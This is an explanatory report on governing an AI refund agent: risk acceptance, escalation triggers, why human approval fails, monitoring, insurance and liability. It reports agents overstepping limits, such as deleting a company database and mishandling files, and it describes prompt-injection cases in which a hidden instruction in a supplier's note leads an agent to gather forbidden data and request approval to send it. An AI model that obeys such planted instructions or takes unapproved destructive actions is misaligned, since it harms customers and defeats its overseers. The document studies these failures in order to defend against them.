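| Decision | Accepted, if staff check 50 random refunds a week |
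| Accepted by | Head of customer service, up to €250,000 a year; finance director for the rest |
| Expiry | After three months, or when the configuration changes |

The record gives no probability for the worst case because the company has no data to estimate one, and writing "very unlikely" would hide that. Instead, the record identifies the control whose failure would cause the loss, and the company can test that control.

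The head of customer service has a conflict of interest, since the agent reduces the department's staffing costs. Having the finance director sign too partly corrects for this. Both need the authority to refuse, meaning they can delay the launch or pay for more controls. If the expert attackers had repeatedly opened strangers' files, refusing would have been right, however small the expected cost to the company, because the travellers would bear the harm.

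An outside assessor can help a company that lacks the expertise to judge its own evidence. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, developed a process that includes a matrix of responsibilities, interviews with everyone involved and a standard report. They tried it on a private firm's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts. They consider the results early evidence that the process finds problems specific to each system.

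### When the agent should return a task to a person

The six agencies recommend that a system's designers or operators, and never the agent, decide which actions need human approval. They also recommend that an agent stop and escalate when a situation is uncertain. An agent that a hidden instruction has fooled may feel no need to escalate in the second case, so the company should put the most important triggers in software outside the model:

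- the payment would exceed €500
- the email is in a language that the company has not tested
- the injection filter has flagged the email or an attachment
- the request affects more than one customer's booking
- the booking record and the payment record disagree
- the agent cannot undo the action and the customer has not confirmed it
- the customer disputes the answer or asks for a person

The trigger for irreversible actions would have helped in the Australian gym case. That case prompted Australia's cybersecurity agency to issue a reminder about using AI carefully, according to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026).

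When the agent hands over a task, a person should be able to change the proposed action as well as approve or reject it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes two options in Amazon's service for building agents. With user confirmation, a person approves the proposed action. With return of control, a person can change the action's details or add information before it goes ahead. The refund agent should use return of control for disputes and pass on a list of what it has already done. Otherwise an employee might not notice that the agent has cancelled the booking but not yet paid the refund.

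### Why approval often fails

An approval step protects the company only if the reviewer can recognise a bad request. Many reviewers could not do so in an experiment reported in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026). In one scenario, an agent is allowed to send an auditor "summary totals only". A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads it to copy the raw invoices into a file, and it then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both allowed, so the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

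Eighty volunteers each judged six safe and six unsafe requests, using one of four screens.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The exact action, the user's original rule and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

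More information clearly helped reviewers. It is less certain that arranging it around the consequence helped, because that layout beat the full log by an adjusted 7.9 percentage points, with a range from 19.7 points better to 3.8 worse. Even with the best screen, reviewers let through almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. The share could well be higher in practice, because half the requests in the experiment were unsafe, and an employee who sees one bad request in a thousand has much less reason to stay alert.

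In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues used software that checked each action against its record of earlier steps. The software blocked the action if the record showed that it was forbidden or could not show that it was allowed. For one agent, this cut the unsafe actions carried out from 43.3% to 5.0%. The two tests are not directly comparable, but they suggest that a company should enforce clear rules with software and save its reviewers for requests that need judgement.

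Lack of time causes similar failures. If a travel company employee spent 33 seconds on each of the 200,000 yearly requests, the reviews would take about 1,840 hours, more than a full-time job. If the triggers sent only 5% of requests to staff, the same hours would allow 11 minutes for each. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that Microsoft has argued for escalating only high-impact or uncertain actions, and that Google DeepMind expects attackers to deliberately wear reviewers out with requests.

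People stop reading approval prompts when they see too many. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt lacked useful information, for example because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, also reports that people click through familiar prompts and sometimes skip review under time pressure. A high approval rate may therefore reflect fatigue, so a company shouldn't treat it as proof that the agent is reliable.

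Fewer prompts do not guarantee better decisions, though. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people wrote their own rules about when an agent had to ask them. They saw fewer prompts for actions that went beyond the task, but approved more of those actions. Users had approved 133 of the 148 such actions that the agents carried out.

A reviewer may also see the problem but lack the authority to act on it. Habli and colleagues mention workplaces where people do not feel safe to disagree with an AI system's decision. If the travel company judges staff by how many refunds they complete per hour, it punishes careful review. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that reviewers have expertise in the task and do not benefit from approving the agent's output. It also suggests planting known errors to see whether reviewers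 catch them. If the company plants 20 wrong refunds a month and staff approve eight, it learns that the approval step is weak before a fraudster exploits it.

### Monitoring and stopping the agent

The weekly sample of 50 refunds in the acceptance record comes to 2,600 a year. If one in a thousand is wrong, staff will find only two or three mistakes a year, so they would not quickly notice if the error rate doubled. Complaints help staff find underpaid refunds, but a customer who wrongly receives €500 seldom complains. The company also needs automatic checks on every payment, such as a comparison with the fare type, and alerts for unusual patterns. A sudden rise in the share of requests granted, or many emails with the same wording, would justify pausing the agent.

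*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for when agents act faster than people can review, and warns that it can begin unnoticed, long before anything fails. In CoSAI's example of how to divide the response, software corrects minor deviations. An operator has five minutes to redirect an agent that approaches a limit, a senior operator has one minute to pause an agent that breaches a policy, and an incident commander has ten seconds to halt an agent after a safety violation.

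A stop button can limit a series of wrong refunds, but only restricted permissions or a confirmation step can prevent a single disastrous command. PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds, so a stop button that took ten seconds to work would have been too slow.

The company also has to check that the button works. For agents as autonomous as the refund agent, CoSAI recommends testing the button monthly or after each deployment. A useful test would halt the agent in the middle of a refund and check which tasks it left unfinished. The company could also stop only part of the agent's work, removing its access to payments but letting it go on answering questions while staff take over the refunds.

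After an incident, the company should preserve the logs and the configuration before anyone repairs the agent, because it will need them for the data protection authority and for any later claim against the lab. It should also report the failure to the lab and correct its list of the lab's claims. If a filter missed an attack that the lab claimed it would catch, the company can no longer rely on that claim, even if the lab has not yet changed its documents.

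### Testing again after a change

A company that repeated every test after every edit would never finish, so it should decide in advance which changes require which tests. For the refund agent, a reasonable list might be:

| Change | What the company repeats |
|---|---|
| New model or fallback model | All tests; staff make the payments until the agent passes |
| Edited instructions | Tests of the affected decisions, plus every failure found so far |
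| New tool, permission or source of data | The hazard analysis, and attacks through the new connection |
| New language | Tests and attacks in that language |
| New fare rules | Requests that fall under those rules |
| A newly published attack | That attack, within days |
| No change for three months | Expert attacks and the decision to accept the risk |

To catch changes that happen without notice, the company could run the same 20 requests every morning and compare the answers, which would cost about €6,600 a year in model fees. Differences in wording would be normal, but a changed refund decision would be a reason to investigate.

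Lee, Zhu and colleagues propose a standard argument for updates. The owner has to show that it followed a controlled process and can return to the old version, that the new version did no worse than the old one, and that live measurements stay within limits set beforehand. Comparing the versions takes the most work. In the previous section, an update raised wrong refunds from 1 to 1.8 in a thousand. The company would need about 27,000 requests on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. No assembler of this size will run that many tests before every update. The company can instead run the 3,000-trial test, then give the new version a small share of real requests and increase that share as long as the checks on payments find no problems.

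If the new version fails the tests and the lab has withdrawn the old one, the travel company must switch to its second model or to staff, who would receive about 550 requests a day.

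## Can insurance take over the risk that remains?

If a faulty model update costs the travel company €2.4 million, the company can recover at most €180,000 from the lab under its contract. Insurance is the usual way to pass on the rest. The company pays a premium and bears losses up to a deductible. The insurer pays for defined losses above that amount, up to a limit.

Insurance suits rare, large losses, but the travel company expects up to 200 wrong refunds a year, costing up to €100,000. An insurer would charge roughly the expected cost of those mistakes plus its own expenses, so the company may as well pay for the mistakes itself.

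An insurance policy also transfers only financial losses, and many countries restrict cover for regulatory fines. After a leak, the company still has to report the breach and answer to the data protection authority, and the managers who accepted the risk still have to explain their decision. Insurance may help travellers, though, by paying for compensation when the company could not afford to compensate 3,000 of them from its own funds.

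### Policies the company probably has

Insurers have covered many AI losses by default because their policies didn't exclude them. Coverage lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). In *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI*, the insurer Chubb expects many AI incidents to resemble familiar claims. It classes a chatbot's leak of personal data as a privacy incident and a model's wrong advice as a possible professional liability claim. The table applies that approach to the refund agent.

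| Policy | What it normally covers | Refund agent example | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| General liability | Injury, property damage, and harms such as defamation | The agent tells an airline that an honest traveller is a fraudster | The policy may exclude AI, and it rarely covers purely financial loss |
| Professional liability, or errors and omissions | Claims that the company did its work negligently | The agent cancels valid bookings | The insurer may refuse to pay what the company owes only because of its contract |
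| Cyber | Security incidents and privacy breaches | A hidden instruction sends a customer's file to a stranger | The agent used access that the company had given it |
| Directors' and officers' liability | Claims against managers | Investors complain that managers exaggerated the agent's reliability | It does not compensate customers |

If the agent pays the wrong person, the loss is the company's own, so a liability policy would not normally cover it. A crime policy might cover the loss if fraud caused it, depending on how the policy describes the deception.

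The cyber policy is the hardest to predict. According to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), most such policies are written for losses from a specific security event, such as a break-in or an employee stealing data. An agent can cause a loss without one. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives prompt injection as an example of the uncertainty, since a policy might cover "unauthorized access to a Computer System" and an insurer could dispute whether a hidden instruction qualifies. The travel company has a reasonable argument for coverage when a fraudster wrote the instruction, but a much weaker one when the agent misreads an airline's email, because there is no attacker. Claims Journal adds that some insurers may treat an agent's costly decision as a non-cyber event even when the agent works as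 designed.

### The new exclusions

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the insurance data company Verisk, drafts the standard forms behind most US general liability policies. In January 2026 it introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Form CG 40 47 removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation). CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury coverage, and CG 35 08 applies to injury and damage from a company's products and completed work.

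Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes the exclusion's definition of generative AI, which covers any machine-based learning system "trained on data with the ability to create content or responses". That describes every agent built on a large language model. The exclusion applies to harm "arising out of" such a system, and the broker Gallagher warns in *What construction companies should know* that it may apply even when AI was only one contributing cause. If the refund agent drafted a defamatory email and an employee approved and sent it, the insurer could still refuse the claim.

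These forms remove little coverage for the refund agent, though, because most of its mistakes cause financial loss, which general liability insurance would not have covered anyway. The forms matter more to a builder whose agent helps schedule cranes, because a mistake there could injure someone.

Exclusions in professional liability policies could hurt the travel company far more. Hopkins, a lawyer at DAC Beachcroft, presented an "absolute" exclusion to a Lloyd's Market Association forum in April. The exclusion, set out in Hopkins's *AI and Policy Wordings* (2026), removes cover for claims based on the use of AI "by any person or entity", so it could apply when the only AI involved belonged to a supplier. It also lists promises "actually or allegedly made by a chatbot or virtual customer service agent", so an airline with this exclusion would have had no cover for Moffatt's claim. Regulators'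 demands that a company investigate or respond to AI risks are excluded too.

The wording closely matches a description of a form that the US insurer W. R. Berkley introduced in 2025 for directors', professional and fiduciary liability. The description appears in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

Nobody has published a reliable count of the policies that contain these exclusions. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO forms, told Insurance Journal in July that interest was strong, but he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. S&P Global cites a *Financial Times* report that AIG, Berkley and Great American had asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for AI claims, but an insurer with permission might not use it. In Hinton (2026), *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, the security specialist Erin Kenneally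 argues that many companies have lost AI cover without realising it. Kenneally's new company sells evidence about AI risk to insurers, so it gains from that concern. Even so, checking a policy takes little effort, and an insurer can add an exclusion in the paperwork for an ordinary renewal.

Cyber insurers, however, are mostly clarifying how their existing wording applies to AI instead of excluding it, according to Claims Journal. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers now expressly include AI, while American ones remain focused on exclusions. A European travel company may therefore find better terms than an American competitor. No leading court case has yet tested the new exclusions.

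### Policies written for AI failures

Some insurance policies for AI failures cover poor performance. Munich Re's aiSure, on sale since 2018, is best known for covering model drift, where a model gets worse as its inputs become less like its training data. Other policies cover liability to third parties, for example when an agent gives a customer false information. Armilla launched such cover through Lloyd's of London in April 2025.

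Performance cover could fill a gap in the travel company's contract with the lab, which doesn't guarantee an error rate. If a policy paid for wrong refunds above one in a thousand, the company could claim €80,000 after the update in the earlier example, which raised the rate to 1.8 in a thousand. The company would have to prove its error rate, but not that the lab did anything wrong.

A buyer should read the policy before relying on the insurer's marketing. Leung and colleagues compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, mostly using public materials. They counted a threat as covered if an insurer's marketing named it, and they warn that their results overstate what the policies themselves would cover. Some products are also narrow. In September, the insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to its intellectual property policy (McGee 2026, *CFC follows Beazley in launching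 affirmative AI coverage*), but that policy would not help with cancelled flights.

Insurers publish few limits and even fewer prices. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco start-up, claims its policies cover losses of up to $50 million, according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*. AgentInsured, an anonymous website and a weak source, lists limits of $25 million for Armilla and $9.25 million for Testudo, another specialist. Any of these limits would exceed the refund agent's €2.4 million loss, so a policy's wording and price matter more to the travel company than its limit.

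### Certification as a condition of cover

AIUC uses an audit against its own standard, AIUC-1, to decide whether to offer insurance and at what price, according to Insurance Journal's *AIUC Emerges From Stealth With $15M Seed* (2025). The standard's 51 requirements cover matters such as human oversight and the handling of passwords and keys. Stan (2026) reports in *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* that the coding platform Lovable obtained the certificate in August. Stan argues that insurance creates firmer accountability than a voluntary code because somebody loses money if the controls fail.

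The voice-agent company ElevenLabs was the first to obtain a policy through AIUC-1. Its agents went through 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories, an average of 417 per category. Even 417 tests without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about 0.7%, and the company's announcement does not include the number of failures. The tests also simulate attacks and known kinds of AI failure, so they would not show how often the refund agent misreads an ordinary fare rule.

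Certification has the same problem as the lab's evaluation. ElevenLabs tells customers that an agent built on its platform is up to 75% of the way to certification, so customers still have to get their own agents certified. One customer did this in four weeks for an agent that answers questions about property. The travel company would also need a certificate for its own configuration. It would need to know what happens after an update, because AIUC-1 requires technical tests every quarter and Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 after only ten weeks.

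*What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, by the security executive Zeltser, identifies a conflict of interest. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. The vendor chooses its auditor and decides which agent, tools and data the audit covers. Zeltser compares this to the credit-rating agencies that took fees from the companies they rated before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders answer that losses on certified agents would fall directly on AIUC. That does give AIUC an incentive to be strict, but the incentive is weaker the more of those losses the insurers behind its policies bear.

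A company without a certificate can still apply to other insurers, but should expect detailed questions. Hopkins's suggested questions cover who checks the AI's output, what training staff receive, how the system resists attack, and how contracts divide the risk. The travel company could answer most of these from its risk-acceptance record. It should answer accurately, because it could lose its cover if the application is misleading.

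### Why insurers find the risk hard to price

Insurers normally set prices from past losses, and agents have produced few. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) argues that waiting for more data will not solve this. The length of the tasks that agents can complete doubles roughly every four months, so last year's claims come from systems that companies no longer use. The paper recommends performance tests as a partial substitute for a loss history. This is sensible, although an insurer would have to test each customer's configuration, which is expensive for a small policy.

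Underwriters may also be too optimistic. Trout and colleagues cite one survey in which nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, and another in which only one in five businesses had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The surveys asked different people, so the gap is suggestive at best. Critics quoted by Rosanes in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* also point out that AIUC led Trout and colleagues' report and sells this kind of insurance.

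The most serious problem is that many policyholders depend on the same few models, while insurance relies on losses being largely independent. According to Trout and colleagues, the three largest model providers account for over 80% of deployments. Leung and colleagues consider this dependence the only new obstacle to insuring AI.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 agents, each with a 1% chance a year of a €1 million loss. If the agents fail independently, the insurer expects 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 losses a year, and the chance of more than 20 is below 0.2%. If instead the agents share one model, which has a 1% chance a year of a fault that makes all of them fail, the expected number is still 10, but each year the insurer has a 99% chance of owing nothing and a 1% chance of owing €1 billion.

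EU rules broadly require insurers to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. If investors want 6% a year for putting that capital at risk, the premium has to cover their return as well as the expected loss of €10,000 per agent. The table ignores the insurer's expenses and other business.

| | Independent agents | Three models, shared equally | One shared model |
|---|---|---|---|
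| Expected losses a year | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of a year without losses | 0.004% | 97% | 99% |
| Losses the insurer must be able to pay | 19 | 333 | 1,000 |
| Break-even premium per agent | €11,000 | €30,000 | €70,000 |

The same average loss costs more than six times as much to insure when every agent depends on one model as when the agents' losses are independent. An insurer can reduce the difference by covering agents built on several labs' models, but there are too few large labs to make the losses close to independent.

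The example exaggerates in one respect, because a model fault rarely affects every agent equally. In the chemistry experiments described earlier, the same model behaved very differently in different harnesses. This variation makes a lab's test results hard to apply, but it also gives an insurer some protection, except when the lab's service goes down and every agent stops at once.

### The €2.4 million loss under a policy

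Suppose the travel company buys professional liability cover with a €100,000 deductible and a €1 million limit above it. The policy covers AI errors, including compensation to customers and the extra cost of correcting mistakes, but not lost sales. When the agent cancels 3,000 valid bookings, the covered loss is €2.1 million, made up of €1.5 million in compensation and €600,000 in extra costs. The insurer pays €1 million of the €2 million that remains after the deductible.

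| Terms | Insurer pays | Company bears |
|---|---|---|
| The whole event is one claim | €1,000,000 | €1,400,000 |
| One claim, with a €5 million limit | €2,000,000 | €400,000 |
| Each cancelled booking is a separate claim | €0 | €2,400,000 |
| The policy excludes failures of the lab's model | €0 | €2,400,000 |

If the insurer treats each booking as a separate claim, the company recovers nothing, because an average booking costs €700, far below the deductible. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan warn that when an AI tool repeats an error, it can be hard to tell whether the policy counts the results as one claim or many. The company should settle this in writing before it buys the policy, and it will usually want a single claim if its agent makes many small mistakes.

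The lab's faulty update caused the whole loss here, so a policy that excluded the lab's model would not cover any of it. Yet Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude failures of upstream model providers for now, because those losses could hit too many customers at once. This is prudent for an insurer, but it may make faults in the model the hardest risk for the travel company to insure and mistakes in its own configuration the easiest. The company can test and correct its configuration, but not the model.

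An insurer that pays a claim normally takes over the company's rights against whoever caused the loss. The insurer's rights are no better than the company's were, so the lab's €180,000 cap limits what it can recover too. An insurer that reads the lab's contract before setting its price will expect to recover very little and will charge the travel company a higher premium.

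## Where should the risk lie?

Under the contracts and insurance policies available today, the travel company usually bears most of a large loss, even when a fault in the lab's model caused it. Whether the law should change that depends on two aims that can conflict: compensating the people harmed, and giving each company a reason to prevent harm.

### Four positions

The case for holding the deployer liable is that it chose the task and the permissions, profits from the agent, and deals with the people the agent might hurt. *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025), a study for the European Parliament, recommends this for high-risk AI. A single operator, usually the last company in contact with the victim, would pay even if it had been careful, and could then sue its suppliers. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues,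 2026) makes the related argument that regulation should target uses and their effects, because the same model can write children's stories or screen tenants, and these uses have little in common except technical features such as the model's size.

Supporters of lab liability say that only the lab can repair its model, and that one repair protects every customer. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues that US courts should treat the development of some advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, which would make developers liable without proof of carelessness. Weil is mainly concerned with catastrophes, but the argument about repairs also applies to smaller losses, such as mistaken refunds.

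A third group would divide responsibility by layer, so that each company answers for what it can know and change. CoSAI's framework divides practical tasks this way, and Barrett and colleagues at Berkeley apply a similar principle to risk assessment. Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft funded, would allocate regulatory responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm.

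Under joint liability, as in the EU's product liability rules, the injured person can collect the full amount from either company, and the companies then divide the cost between themselves. The best argument for it is that the injured person should not have to work out which company's part failed, or go unpaid because one company is bankrupt.

### The economics of accidents

Economists usually compare such rules with a model from the work of Steven Shavell. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) credits Shavell's 1980 paper with the basic results on how liability rules affect precautions and the allocation of risk. The aim in this model is to minimise the total cost of accidents and of preventing them, because preventing the last accident may cost more than the accident itself. With two companies that can each take care, the total is:

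C = x + y + p(x, y) × h

Here C is the total cost to society in a year, x is what the assembler spends on care, and y is what the lab spends. The chance of an accident, p(x, y), depends on both amounts, and h is the harm if an accident happens. The last term, p(x, y) × h, is the expected harm.

A company that bears all the harm has a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. But if the assembler bears it all, the lab gains nothing from its spending and will set y at zero unless customers pay it to do more. If the lab bears it all, the assembler has the same reason to neglect x. Sharing the harm gives both companies an incentive, but a weaker one than bearing all of it would. A company that bears half the harm will skip a €30,000 precaution that prevents €50,000 of expected harm, because its share of the saving is only €25,000.

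Under a negligence rule, a company pays for an accident only if it took too little care. The lab and the company that built the agent then both have a reason to spend the right amount on care, provided that courts know what that amount is. But if both were careful and an accident happens anyway, neither pays, so the victim bears the residual risk.

Negligence also does little to discourage a harmful activity that a company carries out carefully. Suppose automating a type of request saves the travel company €1 each time but costs travellers €1.50 on average, even with proper care. The company can automate these requests and owe nothing under negligence, but would leave them to staff under strict liability. This is a strong reason to make somebody in the chain pay for harm that remains after reasonable precautions.

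### A model fault and a permission setting

Two hypothetical cases show how the rules differ. In one, a model fault costs 1,000 assemblers €10,000 a year each, or €10 million in total, and the lab can remove it for €2 million. In the other, a safer permission setting would cost a single assembler €5,000 and prevent €50,000 of expected loss, but the lab cannot see the setting. Both precautions are worth taking because they cost less than the losses they would prevent.

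| Who bears the loss | Does the lab remove the fault? | Does the assembler change the setting? |
|---|---|---|
| Assembler bears everything | No, unless its customers pay for the repair | Yes |
| Lab bears everything | Yes | No, unless the lab can require and check it |
| Each company pays for its own layer | Yes, if the evidence identifies the model as the cause | Yes, if the evidence identifies the setting as the cause |
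| Each company pays half | Yes: it avoids €5 million for €2 million | Yes: it avoids €25,000 for €5,000 |
| Joint liability, with the bill shared by fault | Yes, if assemblers recover enough from the lab | Yes, if the lab recovers enough from the assembler |

An equal split works here because both precautions are cheap compared with the losses they prevent. Any fixed split would work if the lab's share were above 20% and the assembler's above 10%. An equal split would fail for more expensive precautions, such as the €30,000 one above.

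Joint liability gives the right incentives only if the companies divide the cost between themselves. An assembler that lost €10,000 to the model fault would not spend €60,000 on a case to recover it. If none of the 1,000 assemblers claimed, the lab would keep its €2 million and leave the fault in place. The lab's liability cap would make no difference, since each loss is far below it. The assemblers would need a cheap way to combine their claims.

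### What bargaining could change

If bargaining were free and everyone knew the facts, the companies would agree on both precautions under any of these rules. An assembler that bears the whole loss from the model fault should be willing to pay up to €10,000 a year more for a repaired model. If the lab charged each assembler €3,000 more, it would collect €3 million and make a profit on the repair in the first year.

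*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) explains why this may not happen. In its mathematical model, one lab supplies several competing companies, such as travel agencies whose chatbot might give travelers bad legal advice about cancellations. Only the agencies bear the cost of such errors. The lab still invests in safety because a safer AI model is worth more to the agencies. However, it pays for the safety work before negotiating a fee with each agency separately, so it receives only part of the gain.

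Suppose the lab can capture 15% of what its customers save. Fixing the model fault would earn it €1.5 million, less than the repair would cost, so the customers would keep losing €10 million a year. Together they would be willing to pay €2,000 each for the repair, but each would prefer the others to pay, which Tsoy identifies as a collective-action problem. The lab invests more under flat subscriptions than under per-use charges, which raise its customers' running costs and reduce the gain to be shared.

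When Tsoy makes the lab liable for the errors instead, the results are similar, because the lab can recover its expected liability through higher fees. A change in liability alone may therefore achieve less than expected. But Tsoy's model assumes that customers are alike and fees adjust smoothly, and it covers everyday errors, not catastrophes. Travellers also have no part in the bargaining between a lab and an assembler. If neither company has to compensate travellers, neither has much reason to spend money protecting them.

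If the lab bore the loss, it could offer the assembler a discount for changing the permission setting, but it would need proof of the change. The change creates a net gain of €45,000, so even a €10,000 audit would be worthwhile. The lab could also require the assembler to reimburse it for harm caused by the assembler's own settings. This would restore the assembler's incentive without an audit, as long as the assembler could pay.

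*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a regulator that sets a low minimum safety standard only for companies that adapt a general-purpose model. The lab that built the model can then cut its own safety work, because its customers must make up the difference. In one example with three such companies, two of the final products became less safe than they would have been with no standard. Standards for both the lab and its customers worked better. Tsoy does not find this backfiring effect under different assumptions about costs and competition, so regulators should treat it as a possibility to check for.

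### Hidden information and companies that cannot pay

Any rule based on fault depends on evidence that the companies produce. Reed and colleagues point out that a company with minimal monitoring can plausibly say it did not know about a problem, while a company that monitors carefully creates evidence against itself. A lab could similarly avoid testing for a weakness it would rather not know about. Strict liability removes much of the advantage of not knowing, because ignorance is no defence.

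But full liability for the user can have side effects. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) examines a doctor who is liable for relying on a tool that works less well for disadvantaged patients. The doctor may use the tool less for those patients, so a rule meant to protect them reduces their access to AI. At higher levels of liability, excessive use can return, depending on how the AI company changes its design. Similarly, an assembler might withdraw its agent from customers whose languages the lab has tested least, even though better testing by the lab would have helped them more.

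Deployer liability also works badly when the deployer has little money. Suppose a small assembler has assets of €1 million and a 1% chance each year of causing a €2.4 million loss. The expected harm is €24,000 a year, but the owners can lose only what the company has, so their expected loss is €10,000. They would refuse a €15,000 annual precaution that removed the risk, although it costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. If the accident happened, at least €1.4 million of the victims' losses would go uncompensated.

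One answer is compulsory insurance. A resolution adopted by the European Parliament in 2020 would have made operators of high-risk AI strictly liable and required them to carry insurance. According to Bertolini, it would have capped total compensation for all the victims of one event at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage or certain economic losses. If a €1 million cap had applied in the earlier example, each of the 2,000 travellers whose photo albums were deleted would have received €500 of the €600 they were owed. Bertolini rejects such caps because no single amount suits both a smart-home device and a driverless car. Compulsory insurance would also keep some small companies out of the market, particularly if insurers continued to exclude failures of the lab's model.

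Joint liability lets victims also claim from the lab, which is usually much richer than the assembler. The lab would then have a reason to check which customers can pay for the harm they cause, and might refuse small companies or require them to buy insurance. This would burden small companies, but without joint liability, the victims of an insolvent assembler bear the losses it cannot pay.

### Open-weight models

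The argument for lab liability is much weaker when a developer publishes a model's weights for free. The developer earns no fees to cover claims, may not know who uses the model, and cannot replace copies that others have downloaded. It is also not the only party that can fix the model, since anyone with the weights and enough skill can retrain it. Full liability would discourage many developers from publishing weights.

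Exempting these developers has a drawback too. If labs had to include the cost of accidents in their fees, a free model from an exempt developer would look cheaper. A solvent assembler would account for the whole risk it now bears, but one with few assets would not, so the exemption could attract the companies least able to compensate victims. Compulsory insurance for risky uses would address this better than making volunteers liable. A company that earns money by hosting or supporting an open-weight model is in a different position, because it can charge for the risk and update its own copy.

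### Dividing a joint cause

Dividing responsibility by layer depends on knowing which layer failed. Bertolini gives the example of a driver with a bionic arm who leaves the road and dies. The driver may have made a mistake, the arm may have misread a nerve signal, somebody may have maintained the arm badly, or several of these may have combined.

Bertolini argues that joint liability does not solve this problem, because a court must first establish that each defendant is liable. A maintenance company, for example, should not pay if maintenance had nothing to do with the crash. Making everyone who controls any part of the system pay would avoid that difficulty, but each would then have to insure against the same accident. Bertolini therefore prefers to have a single operator pay, without a dispute over the cause.

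This helps the victim, but the operator faces the same dispute when it tries to recover money from its suppliers. Bertolini argues that an operator with many claims about the same defect can combine them into one case. That might work for a deployer with thousands of customers, but it would not help the 1,000 assemblers with one €10,000 loss each unless they could also combine their claims.

The Shapley value, from game theory, is one way to divide responsibility for a failure caused by a combination of model and configuration. In the earlier example, the travel company's agent failed in 30% of runs, a rival model in the same configuration failed in 2%, and the original model in a plain set-up failed in 1%. Suppose the rival model in the plain set-up never failed. Switching from the rival model to the original then raises the failure rate by 1 point in the plain set-up and by 28 points in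 the company's configuration, an average of 14.5. Switching from the plain set-up to the company's configuration raises it by 2 points with the rival model and by 29 with the original, an average of 15.5. These averages add up to the full 30 points, so the lab would pay about 48% of the loss and the company about 52%.

The calculation is fair to both sides, but its result depends on which rival model and which plain set-up the court chooses for comparison, and the parties would fight over that choice. For small losses, a fixed split would often cost less than working out an accurate one.

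### One accountable party or joint liability?

These rules can both apply, because CoSAI's rule covers repairs and monitoring, while joint liability covers compensation. The travel company could be solely accountable for the payment limit and the lab for the model, and each could still be liable to a traveller for the full amount owed for a deleted album. Having an accountable party for each component would also make it easier to divide the compensation between the companies, because they would have agreed beforehand who was responsible for what.

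They do conflict if "one accountable party" means that the victim can sue only one company. The victim then knows whom to sue, but gets nothing if that company cannot pay. Bertolini leaves room for a compromise in which the provider and the deployer of the AI system are jointly liable. But this would change nothing in the travel company's case, because the company is both provider and deployer. Joint liability would have to include the lab to add a second source of money.

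The best arrangement is probably to let the victim claim from the deployer without proving which component failed, and also from the lab if the model was defective. The companies would then divide the cost according to what each could have prevented, using a fixed split when the cause is unclear. Companies that build agents would need a cheap way to combine small claims, since otherwise the lab would not pay its share in practice.

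### Why the EU withdrew its AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to help people bring fault-based claims. According to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), courts could have ordered companies to disclose technical documents even before a claimant sued. If the claimant proved the other elements of the claim, courts could also have presumed that the fault caused the harm, though the company could have rebutted that presumption.

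The directive would have helped with claims that fall outside the product liability rules, such as claims for purely financial loss. It would not have settled how to divide losses between a lab and an assembler, because it left the underlying liability rules to national law. Another weakness was that, for AI that was not high-risk, the presumption applied only if causation was excessively difficult to prove. The draft also suggested an exception for harm from a human decision based on an AI system's recommendation, although people often follow such recommendations without much scrutiny.

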